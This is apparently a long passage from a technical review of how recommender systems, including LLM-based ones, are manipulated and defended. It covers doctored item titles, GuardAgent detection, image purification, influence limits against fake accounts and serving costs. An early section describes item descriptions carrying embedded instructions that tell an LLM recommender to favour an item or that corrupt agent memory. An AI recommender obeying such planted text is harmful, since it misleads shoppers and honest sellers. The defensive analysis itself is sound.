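A method such as RETURN can clean a user's history, but it does not change sellers' descriptions of the candidate items. An edited description changes an LLM recommender's input at the next request, without retraining, so the operator has to check item texts separately.

### What a few changed words can do

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, measured the effect of altered item titles on RecFormer, which ranks items using the titles in a user's history. They picked 10 per cent of the items in three Amazon categories as targets. Attack programs then tried small changes to each title and kept those that raised the item's score. Before the attack, the average target among beauty products was in the top 50 for 0.46 per cent of users. Swapping three or four words for near-synonyms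 raised this to 2.84 per cent, while general accuracy hardly changed.

In a separate comparison, the synonym attack roughly quadrupled the target items' exposure, while four kinds of shilling, which relies on fake users, left it almost unchanged.

The synonym attack needed about 100 trial queries for each beauty title, and every query had to return the model's score, which a shop would not normally reveal. A seller could test titles on a different recommender instead, but in tests by Zhang and colleagues, doctored titles transferred only between two recommenders built on the same language model.

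Attacks on item text fall into four broad kinds:

- Spelling attacks add typos or stray punctuation.
- Word attacks replace words with synonyms or with other words that fit the context.
- Sentence attacks add praise, or use a language model to rewrite the whole text so that it sounds more attractive.
- Embedded instructions address the recommender directly and tell it to favour the item. *DrunkAgent* (2025) describes an attack through item descriptions that corrupts the memory of recommender agents, which are LLM recommenders that store what they have learned about users and items.

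News publishers can also manipulate a recommender through their headlines. *PACT* (2026) tests attackers who change only an article's title. Some of them train a language model on the recommender's responses to write more effective titles.

### How GuardAgent learns to recognise doctored text

The detector in *GuardAgent* reads an item's text before the recommender does and decides whether someone has doctored it. It consists of language models that follow a list of written rules, and it learns by revising the rules:

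1. A language model writes a few starting rules about what manipulation tends to look like, such as exaggerated claims or false urgency.
2. GuardAgent reads a pair of texts, one genuine and one doctored. It applies the rules, picks the text that seems doctored and gives its reasons.
3. It checks the choice against the correct answer and stores any mistake together with the reasons.
4. After three mistakes, a stronger model compares the genuine and doctored texts in those pairs, looks for patterns they share and revises the rules. It changes existing rules where it can, to keep the list short.
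5. To screen a new text, GuardAgent finds the three most similar texts among its past cases. A language model reads these with their correct labels, applies the current rules and returns a decision with an explanation.

The recommender does not change, but the detector has to learn from labelled examples. The researchers created these examples by running known attacks, and most operators would have to do the same because they have few confirmed cases.

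The task also becomes harder after the learning stage. In step 2, GuardAgent compares two texts, exactly one of which is doctored, so it only has to pick the more suspicious one. In step 5, it must judge a single text without a genuine version to compare it with.

### GuardAgent's results

The *GuardAgent* experiments used musical instruments on Amazon and businesses on Yelp. Six spelling, word and sentence attacks altered the items' titles. The researchers trained on 70 per cent of the examples and tested on the other 30 per cent. In the table, recall is the share of altered texts that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine texts that it flags.

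| Detector | Amazon recall | Amazon false positive rate | Yelp recall | Yelp false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Language model with similar examples | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Language model with random examples | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Language model with fixed rules | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Language model with instructions only | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
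| Small language model fine-tuned as a classifier | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Perplexity detector | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The perplexity detector flags improbable text. It fails on product titles because even genuine ones are improbable strings of brand names, sizes and features. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on sports products, perplexity averaged 2,159 for genuine titles and 2,071 for titles with synonyms swapped in, so the altered titles were rated slightly more probable than the genuine ones.

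GuardAgent also performed worst on changed words, particularly on Yelp. A plausible synonym is harder to spot than a typo or an exaggerated claim, and Yelp's business names vary more than product titles do.

Revising the rules helped only when the model used several mistakes together. When it used one mistake at a time, recall on Amazon fell to 0.67, below the 0.79 it achieved with similar examples and no rules. Badly revised rules can therefore be worse than none. On Yelp, recall was higher with the examples alone (0.65) than with the rules alone (0.54).

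The researchers also tested GuardAgent on the DrunkAgent attack, which it had not seen during learning. It detected every case with almost no false alarms. However, the attack may have been easy to spot, because the example printed in *GuardAgent* contains direct commands, headings in capitals and long runs of exclamation marks, and the detector's starting rules already covered some signs of this sort. The result is therefore little evidence of how GuardAgent would handle a new attack that uses ordinary language.

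The main test's results are probably better than they would be in a shop, for two reasons. First, the test included only attacks that had succeeded in promoting an item. This is sensible, since a failed attack does little harm, but it means the doctored texts were a selected group. Second, the genuine texts were the items' original titles, so the test didn't cover honest sellers who had recently made a title more appealing. One of the six attacks is to ask a language model for a more appealing title, and many honest sellers now do the same.

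### Why most flags would be wrong

About half of the texts in the test were doctored, and 97 per cent of GuardAgent's flags on Amazon were correct. Doctored items are much rarer in a real catalogue. Suppose a shop has 1,000,000 items, of which 1,000 are doctored, and GuardAgent performs as it did on Amazon:

- It flags 1,000 × 0.88 = 880 doctored items.
- It flags 999,000 × 0.03 = 29,970 honest items.
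- The share of correct flags is 880 / 30,850, or about 3 per cent.

Staff would have to check 35 flagged items for each doctored one they found. At two minutes per item, checking all the flagged items would take more than 1,000 hours. The false positive rate would have to fall from 3 per cent to about 0.09 per cent for half the flags to be correct at a recall of 0.88. With the Yelp figures, the screen would flag 680 doctored and 9,990 honest items, so about 6 per cent of flags would be correct.

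The operator can improve these odds by first screening items that are more likely to be doctored. Suppose 10,000 items rose sharply in the recommendations after their text was changed in the past month, and 800 of them are doctored. At the same error rates, GuardAgent would flag 704 doctored and 276 honest items, so 72 per cent of flags would be correct. The real figure would probably be lower, because this group also includes items from honest sellers whose improved titles worked. Still, it makes sense to screen an item when its text changes, because the number of screenings then depends on the number of edits rather than the number of requests.

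False positive rates can vary widely between catalogues. In *GEO-Bench*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to rate how manipulative product descriptions were. They chose a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of the original texts on four data sets, but it flagged 43 per cent on a fifth. The fifth set had only 30 items, so the exact figure is unreliable, but an operator should measure the false positive rate on its own catalogue before acting on any flags.

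### What to do with a flagged item

*GuardAgent* recommends human review for decisions with serious consequences. Its written explanations should make this review quicker by showing which rule the text supposedly broke. Unless the listing is new, the reviewer can also compare the text with its previous version and restore that version if the change looks manipulative.

A language model can also rewrite the text in neutral terms. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple form of this by asking GPT-3.5 to correct spelling errors and substituted words in doctored titles. For beauty products, the table shows the share of users who had the average target in their top 50.

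| Attack | Original title | Doctored title | Corrected title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0.46% | 2.13% | 0.59% |
| Stray punctuation | 0.46% | 1.65% | 0.60% |
| Synonyms | 0.46% | 2.84% | 2.01% |
| Words that fit the context | 0.46% | 2.71% | 2.04% |

The corrections removed about nine tenths of the gain from spelling attacks but only about a third from word attacks. On sports products, they removed just 3 per cent of the gain from synonyms. A stronger model might do better, but it would have the same difficulty as a detector because a well-chosen synonym doesn't look like an error.

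The operator could also rewrite every listing without using a detector, but this affects honest sellers too. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with moving flagged listings to the bottom of the ranking. In the tests, a language model ranked ten products for a query without the shopper's personal history, so the results apply more directly to search than to recommendation. The attackers added long arguments or invented testimonials to a listing. The SCI-Defense detector uses a language model to score five persuasive techniques, such as disparaging named rivals or leading the reader step by step to a verdict, and flags a listing if any one score is high.

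| Outcome | Rewrite every listing | Cut every listing to 500 characters | Move flagged listings to the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks blocked | 98 of 105 | 104 of 105 | 104 of 105 |
| Honest listings altered or moved down | 100% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Honest listings pushed out of the top three | 43 of 1,078 | 48 of 1,078 | 6 of 1,078 |

The 120 queries had only 360 top-three places between them. Honest sellers lost 43 of those places, about one in eight, because of the rewriting.

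The detector works well only when the attacker argues openly. In tests by Yu and colleagues, it flagged 2 per cent of rewrites that merely sounded more confident and 3 per cent of those with made-up statistics. These milder methods promoted few items, but across all five kinds of manipulative rewrite, the defence of rewriting every listing blocked 35 of the 51 successful attacks, while the detector blocked 10. However, of 44 listings with harmless improvements in style that had reached the top three, rewriting pushed 30 back out, while the detector pushed out none.

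Nimase and colleagues found similar gaps. Their language model, set to flag 6 per cent of original descriptions, flagged 76 per cent of rewrites that added quotations but only 10 per cent of those that adopted an authoritative tone. For rewrites that combined several styles, a simple list of promotional words flagged 74 per cent and the model 31 per cent. Together, the list and the model flagged 10 per cent of the original descriptions, which would be 100,000 items in a catalogue of a million.

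Moving every flagged item to the bottom is therefore risky unless most flags are correct. In the million-item shop example, it would demote 34 honest items for each doctored one. A milder response is to stop a flagged item from gaining exposure until someone reviews it, for example by scoring it with its previous text. An honest seller would then temporarily lose only the benefit of the latest edit.

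### Reconstructing images before the model reads them

Some recommenders also use product pictures. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020) notes that sellers typically supply these pictures themselves. One widely used model, VBPR, turns each picture into 2,048 numbers and combines them with the item's embedding. Pixel changes too small for a shopper to notice can therefore change the item's score, even if the model is not retrained.

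Yin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, placed two neural networks in front of an unchanged VBPR model. The first reconstructs every picture to remove any planted pixel changes while preserving the visible content. The second measures how much the reconstruction differs from the original, and a large difference suggests that someone has doctored the picture. They trained the first network on pairs of clean and doctored pictures, so this defence also needs examples of attacks.

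The main test used men's clothing and accessories from Amazon, with about 34,000 users and 111,000 items. For each user, the model ranked one item the user had chosen against 100 random ones. The table shows how often the chosen item ranked in the top ten. The one-step attack changes all the pixels once, in the direction that most damages the ranking, and the repeated attack does this many times in smaller steps.

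| Pictures | No defence | Reconstruction | Reconstruction with random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.426 | 0.426 | 0.426 |
| One-step attack | 0.029 | 0.410 | 0.409 |
| Repeated attack | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.272 |

Reconstruction barely reduced accuracy on clean pictures and recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to the weaker attack. Against the stronger attack, it recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy. Shrinking each reconstructed picture by a small random amount and padding the edges raised this to nearly two thirds.

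Yin and colleagues report similar results for a second recommender, DVBPR, but these results should not count as separate evidence. Apart from rounding, each DVBPR figure is 1.112 times the matching VBPR figure, under every attack and on both data sets. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce the same ratio throughout.

These attacks made recommendations worse in general. A further test used four attacks that tried to promote particular items, and measured the average rise in the targets' scores. At the middle attack strength, reconstruction removed 87 to 98 per cent of that rise. The paper doesn't report how many users still had the targets in their lists, so the effect on exposure is unknown.

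The network that detects doctored pictures classified 94.6 per cent of pictures correctly at that strength, on a test set in which about half were doctored. If its errors were split evenly between doctored and unaltered pictures, it would flag about 5 per cent of the unaltered ones. In a catalogue with few doctored items, its flags would be even less reliable than GuardAgent's. Reconstruction avoids this problem because the operator can apply it to every picture without deciding which ones are doctored.

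None of the attackers took the defence into account. Yin and colleagues computed the pixel changes using only the recommender, but an attacker who knew about the reconstruction network could look for changes that survive it. According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), attackers similarly broke DiffPure, a well-known method for purifying images before classification, by calculating how each pixel change would pass through the entire purification process.

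A seller can also doctor the picture and the text together. *VENOMREC* used clothing data to test such an attack on LLM recommenders that read both. When the recommender's prompt contained no worked examples, the promoted items' exposure in top-20 lists was 0.732 without a defence. Two methods that cleaned up the text but did not examine the pictures lowered it to 0.674 and 0.636.

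## Limiting how much any rater can influence a user's recommendations

Text and image screens often fail to recognise manipulation correctly. An operator can avoid having to recognise it by capping how far any one rater can change a given user's recommendations, and raising the cap only for raters whose ratings have helped that user. A fake account could then do little harm to a user until its ratings had helped that user.

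### Reputation earned from one user's verdicts

In *The influence limiter*, Resnick and Sami (2007) proposed a wrapper that takes an item's ratings in the order they arrived and tracks how each one changes the prediction for one user. The idea comes from prediction markets, where traders profit by moving the price towards the right answer and lose money by moving it away.

Suppose predictions run from 0 (the user will dislike the item) to 1 (the user will like it). Each rater has a reputation R with this user, which starts close to 0. When a rating arrives, let x be the current prediction and y the prediction the recommender would make if it counted the new rating in full. The limiter moves only part of the way from x to y:

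new prediction = x + β(y − x), where β is the smaller of R and 1.

If the user later gives a verdict v, which is 1 for a good item and 0 for a bad one, the limiter updates the rater's reputation:

new R = R + β[(x − v)² − (y − v)²].

For example, suppose a new fake account with a reputation of 0.0001 promotes a bad item. The prediction is 0.2 before the account's rating and would be 0.9 if the rating counted in full, but the limiter raises it only to 0.20007. When the user dislikes the item, the account's reputation falls by 0.0001 × (0.81 − 0.04) = 0.000077, which leaves 0.000023. The rating increases the squared error by 0.000028, which is less than the reputation the account loses.

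This holds in general because squared error curves upwards, so moving a small part of the way towards a bad prediction adds less than that share of the error that moving all the way would add. Reputation also can't fall below 0, so a rater's total damage, minus any help the rater gave, can't exceed the starting reputation. If 1,000 fake raters start at 0.0001 each, they can do at most 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 units of net damage, where one unit is the damage from turning a perfect prediction into a completely wrong one.

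Resnick and Sami show in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008) that an operator can cap the total damage from n fake accounts at c by starting every rater with an influence limit of c/n. This cap holds regardless of how many raters are honest, and raters who want as much influence as possible do best by rating honestly.

### Damage that the bound does not count

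The limit of 0.1 applies to one user, or to a group of users who all receive the same recommendations. On a service with a million users, the same 1,000 accounts could do up to 100,000 units of damage in total, at 0.1 per user.

Small errors can also change a top-K list when scores are close. Suppose a bad item scores 0.699 and the last item on the list scores 0.700. Raising the bad item to 0.701 gets it onto the list and adds less than 0.003 to the squared error. The 1,000 fakes could do this almost 30 times before they used up their reputation.

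Items that the user never rates are a larger gap, because raters lose reputation only after the user rates an item. If all 1,000 fake raters push a prediction towards 1, they can raise it from 0.2 to about 0.28, and they can repeat this on any number of unrated items.

The limiter also gives credit only for a rating's immediate effect. Yu, Shi and colleagues, in *DSybil* (2009), point out that attackers can rush to cast the first votes for an item that is about to become popular. Honest voters would soon have produced the same prediction, but the attackers gain the reputation and can later use it to promote a bad item. The limiter counts no net damage, yet the user is worse off than if the attackers had never voted. Resnick and Sami acknowledge that a false rating can also change how the recommender interprets later ratings. An attacker who knows the algorithm can predict this effect.

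### The cost to honest newcomers

The limiter at first gives honest newcomers almost no influence, just as it does fakes. Suppose an honest newcomer with a reputation of 0.0001 repeatedly recommends items the user turns out to like, and each rating would move the prediction from 0.2 to 0.9. Each item the user likes multiplies the newcomer's reputation by 1.63. The reputation reaches 0.013 after 10 items and 0.15 after 15, and the newcomer has full influence only after 19.

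Few pairs of users share that many items. Two average ML-1M users who chose their films at random would have only about seven in common, and seven helpful ratings would raise the newcomer's reputation to only 0.003. Real users overlap more because they watch the same popular films, but a rater gains reputation only from ratings made before the user rated the same film.

Protecting against more fakes makes newcomers wait longer, but the wait grows slowly. To tolerate ten times as many fakes with the same limit on damage, the operator divides the starting reputation by ten, which adds about five helpful ratings to a newcomer's wait.

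Resnick and Sami proved that, in the worst case, any equally robust system must discard an amount of information from each genuine rater that grows with log(n/c). This is because a well-informed rater and a random guesser look alike until both have rated many items. Therefore, no useful recommender can hold damage to a fixed limit against an unlimited number of fake raters.

### DSybil and very large numbers of fakes

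DSybil tolerates far more fakes by assuming more about honest users. Yu and colleagues designed it for services such as Digg, a news site where people voted for stories they found interesting. It assumes that each item is either good or bad for a given user, that the user reports back on every item consumed, and that some honest voters share the user's taste. It keeps a trust score for every voter, separately for each user. All scores start at 0, and each recommendation follows these rules:

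1. An item qualifies if the people who voted for it have a combined trust of at least 1. DSybil recommends any qualifying item. If there is none, it picks an item at random.
2. If the user likes an item that had not qualified, DSybil divides 0.5 units of trust among its voters who had none, then doubles the trust of everyone who voted for it.
3. If the user dislikes the item, DSybil halves the trust of everyone who voted for it.
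4. If the user likes an item that had qualified, nobody's trust changes.

The last rule stops fake accounts from earning trust by voting for items that DSybil would have recommended anyway. Attackers can also exploit this rule by voting for good items until DSybil would recommend those items anyway, so that honest voters earn no trust by voting for them.

Suppose 1,000 fake accounts vote for the same good item as one honest reader with the user's taste. Each voter receives about 0.0005 units of trust, which then doubles to 0.001. The honest reader needs ten more doublings before their vote alone can qualify an item. With 10 billion fake accounts, that rises to 34 doublings, so ten million times as many fakes delay the honest reader by only 24 doublings.

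In general, the expected number of bad items the user consumes is at most on the order of D log M. M is the largest number of fake votes on any one item, and D is the smallest number of like-minded honest users whose votes together cover a fair share of the good items, such as 60 per cent. Yu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this growth rate. The result is consistent with Resnick and Sami's, because the damage still grows with the number of fake votes and has no fixed limit.

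The guarantee is useful only if D is small. In a year of Digg data, with 36,103 stories and about 45 million votes, D was below 5 even when only 1 per cent of users shared the reader's taste. D was this low because a few very active people voted on a huge number of stories.

Yu and colleagues then calculated the worst case for someone who reads 20 stories a day from a pool of 100 good and 100 bad stories. With 10 billion fake votes on a story, against an average of 1,239 honest ones, about 12 per cent of the stories the person read would be bad. The figure would fall to 6 per cent if they had used DSybil for a day before the attack began, or 4 per cent if they had used it for a month. In a simulation without an attack, it was 1.3 per cent.

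These figures come partly from invented data. Digg's records didn't show which stories a reader would dislike, so the researchers added the bad stories themselves and chose the like-minded users at random. The percentages are also based on one person giving about 7,200 verdicts in a year. Someone who gives far fewer would use a larger share of them to build up trust.

### Christiano's guarantee for every honest group

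The influence limiter and DSybil both require a user to get advice from the same rater many times. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) presents a protocol for communities where this rarely happens and trust therefore has to pass through chains of acquaintances.

A central planner stores a probability P for every pair of a user and an item, which is the chance that it lets the user go ahead with that item. All the probabilities start at 1. After each reported outcome, a learning algorithm chooses two numbers for every pair, J (for "join") and C (for "cut"), and the planner updates the probability:

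new P = (1 − J − C)P + J.

For instance, if P is 0.8, a cut of 0.25 lowers it to 0.6 and a join of 0.25 raises it to 0.85. Because the planner adjusts the old probabilities instead of replacing them, it can build up complicated patterns of who should use what.

The guarantee compares an honest group's total payoff with what its members would have received if they had known the best items in advance and used only those. The shortfall is at most of the order of

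ρ(NT²)^(1/3),

where N is the number of users and items, T the number of interactions and ρ the largest possible payoff. This holds for every honest group at once, so people with incompatible tastes can share the system.

The protection against each fake account is much weaker than the influence limiter's. If participants average k interactions each, every additional fake account can raise the honest users' total loss by on the order of ρk^(2/3), where ρ is the largest payoff. When k is 1,000, that is 100ρ, ignoring constant factors. Christiano writes that the bounds are not tight enough to discourage someone who can easily create many accounts.

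He also calls the protocol "far from practical". It handles one interaction at a time and relies on honest users to report their payoffs truthfully. After every interaction on ML-1M, the planner would have to solve an optimisation problem over a table with about 29,000 rows and columns.

### Why nearest-neighbour methods can stay open to manipulation

Some recommenders reduce the influence of fakes without keeping reputations. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, studied a class they call linear. If such a system learns from honest and fake data together, its picture of what users are like is a weighted average of the pictures it would have learned from each part alone. (The name does not refer to the multiplication in matrix factorisation, which the theorem does not automatically cover.)

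As a user rates more items, it becomes clearer that the honest picture fits this user better, and the system gives the fake one less weight. Let r be the share of fake accounts and n the number of items the user has rated. The average distortion of the predictions is then at most

(1/n) × ln(1/(1 − r)).

For predictions of whether a user will like an item, the resulting loss of accuracy is at most the square root of half this figure. To keep the loss below 5 percentage points, a user would need to rate 7 items if 3 per cent of accounts are fake, 22 if 10 per cent are, and 139 if half are.

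One linear method, kernel density estimation, works much like an automatic cap on each rater. It stores the individual ratings and weights each rater by how well their ratings match the user's. With Yan and Van Roy's settings, if the user gives a film five stars, a rater who gave it four gets about one-sixth the weight of an otherwise identical rater who gave it five. The weights change as the user rates more films, without retraining.

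Nearest-neighbour methods lack this guarantee, because a fake profile that has already misled the user can remain a neighbour. In Yan and Van Roy's counterexample, all honest users agree about every product, but each leaves some products unrated. For each honest user, the attacker creates a fake profile that copies all of that user's ratings and gives the products the user left unrated the opposite of their honest ratings.

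The fakes remain as similar to the user being served as the honest accounts are, however many products that user has rated. For every second product, two thirds of the neighbours give the correct rating of 1 and one third give 0, so the prediction is 2/3, and more ratings from the user never reduce this error. RVD also relies on neighbours, so it could have the same weakness.

The counterexample is extreme, since half of all accounts are fake. Yan and Van Roy also ran a test with ratings of 500 films by 4,000 Netflix users, adding fake accounts that promoted half the films and made up 10, 30 or 50 per cent of all accounts. In this test, the nearest-neighbour method did improve as users rated more films, up to the maximum of 40. But its predictions remained more distorted than those of kernel density estimation and of a method that becomes closer to linear as its data grows. Its distortion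 was also far above the bound for linear methods, while the other two stayed below it.

The bound is an average over many items, so it does not protect any particular one. An attacker who promotes a single product could badly distort the prediction for that product while hardly changing the average. PORE's guarantee has a similar gap.

### Fitting a cap to a deployed recommender

An operator can't simply add the influence limiter to a poisoned matrix factorisation or neural model. The limiter needs a starting prediction that the fakes have not influenced, plus the prediction before and after each rating, but a trained model provides only the final prediction. To reconstruct the sequence of predictions exactly for ML-1M, the operator would have to update the model a million times, once for each rating.

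The damage bound holds whatever method produces the individual predictions, so the operator could compute them with a simple neighbourhood method and start from a fixed value such as 0.5. But the result would be a second recommender without the base model's accuracy.

DSybil is easier to combine with an existing model, because it needs only a record of who voted for what and the user's verdicts. Yu and colleagues note that when several items qualify, any other algorithm can choose among them without weakening the guarantee, so the base model could rank them even if it is poisoned. But when nothing qualifies, DSybil has to recommend at random, because if it chose the item with the most trusted voters, the number of bad recommendations could grow in proportion to the number of fake accounts. Few shops would accept random recommendations for new customers. DSybil also doesn't suit star ratings,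 since it treats every item as good or bad.

Christiano's protocol could in principle also vet a base model's suggestions, because it evaluates whether a user should watch a given film rather than choosing one for them.

All three designs need many verdicts from each user. Clicks are more plentiful than ratings, but clickbait makes them a less reliable sign of what a user likes. Pooling verdicts from many users would build reputations faster, but attackers could then add false verdicts. Resnick and Sami left the question of how to combine several users' verdicts safely to future work.

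It is unclear whether any commercial recommender uses one of these designs. Yu and colleagues built DSybil as a software toolkit and planned to try it in a real service, but their paper reports only calculations and simulations.

*Anduin* (2026), which proposes a reputation system for a marketplace of AI agents, shows why it isn't enough to count the customers who share a seller with a buyer. A fake customer can make one tiny payment to a seller the buyer already uses and another to the seller it wants to promote. At one cent per payment, 1,000 fake customers cost $20.

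*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents edit, comes closer to an influence limit. Every new identity starts with the same minimal voting weight and earns more only when its contributions pass review. If the minimum were 0.0001, 1,000 new fake identities would have a combined weight of 0.1, as in the influence limiter. But an identity's weight is the same for everyone, so the protocol does not measure how useful a rater has been to a particular user. According to the paper, enough fakes can still outweigh established members, and a waiting period does little to stop a patient attacker, so it recommends additional measures such as rate limits on activity.

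## What adaptation for each user costs to run

Unlike the influence limiter, RVD works with the model an operator already has, but it fine-tunes that model on the user's neighbours at every request. Xu and colleagues measured the delay on Yelp, their largest data set. The last two columns of the table show their times converted into capacity. A worker is a copy of the program that handles one request at a time. At 1,000 requests a second, a service that takes 0.131 seconds per request keeps 1,000 × 0.131 = 131 workers busy.

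| Base model | Neighbours | Seconds per user without RVD | With RVD | Busy workers without RVD | With RVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRec | 100 | 0.007 | 0.131 | 7 | 131 |
| CDAE | 200 | 0.162 | 1.268 | 162 | 1,268 |
| Matrix factorisation | 100 | 0.007 | 0.056 | 7 | 56 |
| NSVD | 900 | 0.169 | 0.595 | 169 | 595 |

A real service would need more workers than this, because requests arrive unevenly and would otherwise have to queue.

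### Time limits on large platforms

Xu and colleagues call the delay "tolerable and negligible" for one user, but large platforms work to much tighter limits. According to *RelayGR* (2026), a recommender has to answer 99 out of 100 requests within a few hundred milliseconds. Several steps share this time, so only tens of milliseconds remain for the detailed ranking.

Reports on individual systems give similar figures. The *TransX Technical Report* (2026) describes a social platform that allows less than 50 milliseconds at the 99th percentile for scoring 500 to 1,200 candidates. *RecoGEM* (2026) reports a 99th-percentile latency below 80 milliseconds, with traffic of up to 60,000 requests a second. *UNIQUE* (2026) gives a figure of 89 milliseconds for a feed recommender, and *IntHQ* (2026) gives 100 milliseconds for the map service Amap.

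With RVD, matrix factorisation would exceed the 50-millisecond limit on a typical request, AutoRec would exceed all four figures, and CDAE would take more than a second. But CDAE and NSVD take over 160 milliseconds even without RVD, which suggests slow code or hardware, and Xu and colleagues don't say what hardware they used. If a production version ran ten times as fast, matrix factorisation with RVD would take about 6 milliseconds and AutoRec 13, which might be fast enough, but CDAE would still take 127.

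Money may be less of an obstacle than delay. *UNIQUE* puts the cost of inference at about $0.0013 per 1,000 requests, or $112 a day at 1,000 requests a second. RVD made matrix factorisation eight times slower. If it also made each request eight times as expensive, inference would cost about $900 a day. The multiple could be much higher on a large platform, because some of RVD's computation grows with the number of users and items.

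### Where the time goes

On Yelp, RVD adds 49 milliseconds to matrix factorisation and 1,106 milliseconds to CDAE. The neighbour search covers the same users whichever model RVD protects, so it probably takes no more than 49 milliseconds with either. At least 95 per cent of the time added to CDAE would then come from other steps, mainly the fine-tuning.

On a platform with 300 million users, the search would also become a serious computational burden. If each embedding has 64 four-byte numbers, comparing one user with all the others means reading about 77 gigabytes, versus less than 4 megabytes for the Yelp dataset. The published algorithm also sorts all the distances, but a program only needs to keep the k smallest as it computes them.

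The service then has to fetch the neighbours' histories. *MUSE* (2025) describes a system for display advertising on Taobao that reads up to 100,000 past interactions per user. The system's main bottleneck is fetching this data over the network. RVD with k = 100 would have to fetch 100 histories for each request.

Training on one neighbour takes roughly three times as much computation as making one prediction, because the program must also calculate how each parameter affected the error. One pass over 100 neighbours therefore takes about as much computation as 300 predictions. AutoRec became only 19 times slower with RVD, perhaps because the hardware processed many neighbours in parallel. If so, RVD uses more of a shared processor's capacity than you would expect from its running time.

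Adapting to each user also takes memory. Other people's requests can't use parameters that RVD has adapted for one user, so each request in progress needs its own copy of whatever changes. At 64 numbers per item, the item embeddings would take up only about 7 megabytes for Yelp, but 26 gigabytes for a catalogue of 100 million items, which is far too much to copy for every request.

Separate copies also prevent ordinary batching, in which a processor runs many users through the same parameters at once. Amap handles up to 30,000 requests a second on 150 graphics processors (GPUs), or 200 per GPU. With an average response time of 40 milliseconds, each GPU has about eight requests in progress. If each GPU could handle only one request at a time, and every request took 56 milliseconds, as with matrix factorisation using RVD, the same traffic would need 1,680 GPUs.

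RVD would still allow some work to be shared, since every candidate in a request goes through the same adapted model. The system could calculate the user's side of the model once and reuse it for all the candidates. *MixFormer* (2026) reports that serving became over 30 per cent faster with this kind of reuse.

### Finding neighbours faster

For matrix factorisation, Xu and colleagues suggest a K-D tree, which repeatedly divides the users by one coordinate of their embeddings at a time so that a search can skip most of them. In theory, the search time grows with the logarithm of the number of users. The tree works well for embeddings with a few coordinates, but with dozens, the search often has to check most of it.

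Approximate search is more practical. It groups similar embeddings in advance and examines only the most promising groups, so it sometimes misses a true neighbour and returns a slightly more distant one. Amap already uses approximate search to match users with places. RVD could probably tolerate a few misses, since moderate changes in k usually made little difference to its results.

An operator can also store each user's neighbours and update the lists periodically, as Xu and colleagues propose. Lists of 100 neighbours for 300 million users would fill about 120 gigabytes. With matrix factorisation, the lists stay accurate until the system recomputes the embeddings, except that they omit new accounts. In a sequential model, the user's representation can change with every click, so a stored list may soon reflect outdated interests.

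For users who weren't in the training data, Xu and colleagues suggest using the stored neighbours of the most similar training user. They say the computation this takes is proportional to the length of one embedding, regardless of the number of users. But finding the most similar user first requires a separate search.

None of these methods shortens the fine-tuning, which accounts for most of the delay with three of the four models on Yelp.

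### Preparing recommendations in advance

Large platforms often do heavy computation outside the live request. Amap assembles each user's history beforehand and looks it up when the user arrives. *LLaTTE* (2026) reports that at Meta, a large model computes user embeddings in the background and stores them for a smaller model that ranks advertisements live. The background model is allotted 45 times as much computation as the live one for processing user histories.

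An operator could run RVD in the same way, adapting the model for each user overnight and storing only the resulting list. For Yelp's 14,575 users, one worker would need about 14 minutes with matrix factorisation and five hours with CDAE. For 300 million users at 0.056 seconds each, adapting the model would take 194 workers a full day, not counting the neighbour search.

Adapting the model for every user once a day, ahead of their visits, saves computation only if people return often. At 10,000 requests a second, adapting it live for each request would keep 560 workers busy, almost three times as many as the daily approach. At 1,000 requests a second, live adaptation would need only 56 workers, because most of the 300 million users would not visit on a given day. In that case, the operator could adapt the model at a user's first visit and reuse the list of recommendations for the rest of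 the day.

Background work can also use machines that would otherwise be idle. Traffic in the *RecoGEM* system varies from about 5,000 requests a second in quiet periods to more than 50,000 at peak. Live adaptation would need enough workers to handle the peak.

A stored list doesn't reflect what the user has clicked since it was made, or items added to the catalogue since then. This might be acceptable for a film service but not for news. One compromise is to store a longer list of perhaps 1,000 items and have the base model rank it live. A promoted item that RVD has kept off the list then can't reach the user, but if one gets onto the list, the poisoned base model can still move it to the top.

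### Adapting only the items about to be scored

With matrix factorisation, it may be possible to save much more computation without changing the scores. In the earlier worked example, RVD kept the user embeddings fixed and counted unrated items as 0, so the correction to each item depended only on that item's embedding and the neighbours' embeddings and ratings. The system therefore needs to correct only the items it is about to score.

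Suppose a request has 1,200 candidates, 100 neighbours and embeddings of 64 numbers. One training step takes about 1,200 × 100 × 64 × 2 = 15 million multiplications, half to predict the neighbours' ratings and half to correct the embeddings. Adapting a full catalogue of a million items would take 12.8 billion. Adapting only the candidates also shrinks the temporary copy from 256 megabytes to about 0.3, and the program can discard it afterwards without changing the stored parameters. Requests from different users can run in one batch again, since they need the same calculation on different small tables.

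Xu and colleagues didn't test this version. It also relies on the base model to pick the candidates, so promoted items could still crowd out some honest ones at that stage. In an autoencoder, the items share parameters, so the shortcut doesn't work. An operator could fine-tune only the last layer of such a model, but any false associations in the earlier layers would remain.

### Adapting only some requests

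At 1,000 requests a second, running RVD on only a tenth of requests would reduce the workers needed for matrix factorisation from 56 to about 12. But nine out of ten lists would remain manipulated, and the operator has no easy way to choose which requests to defend, because a successful attack can reach nearly every user.

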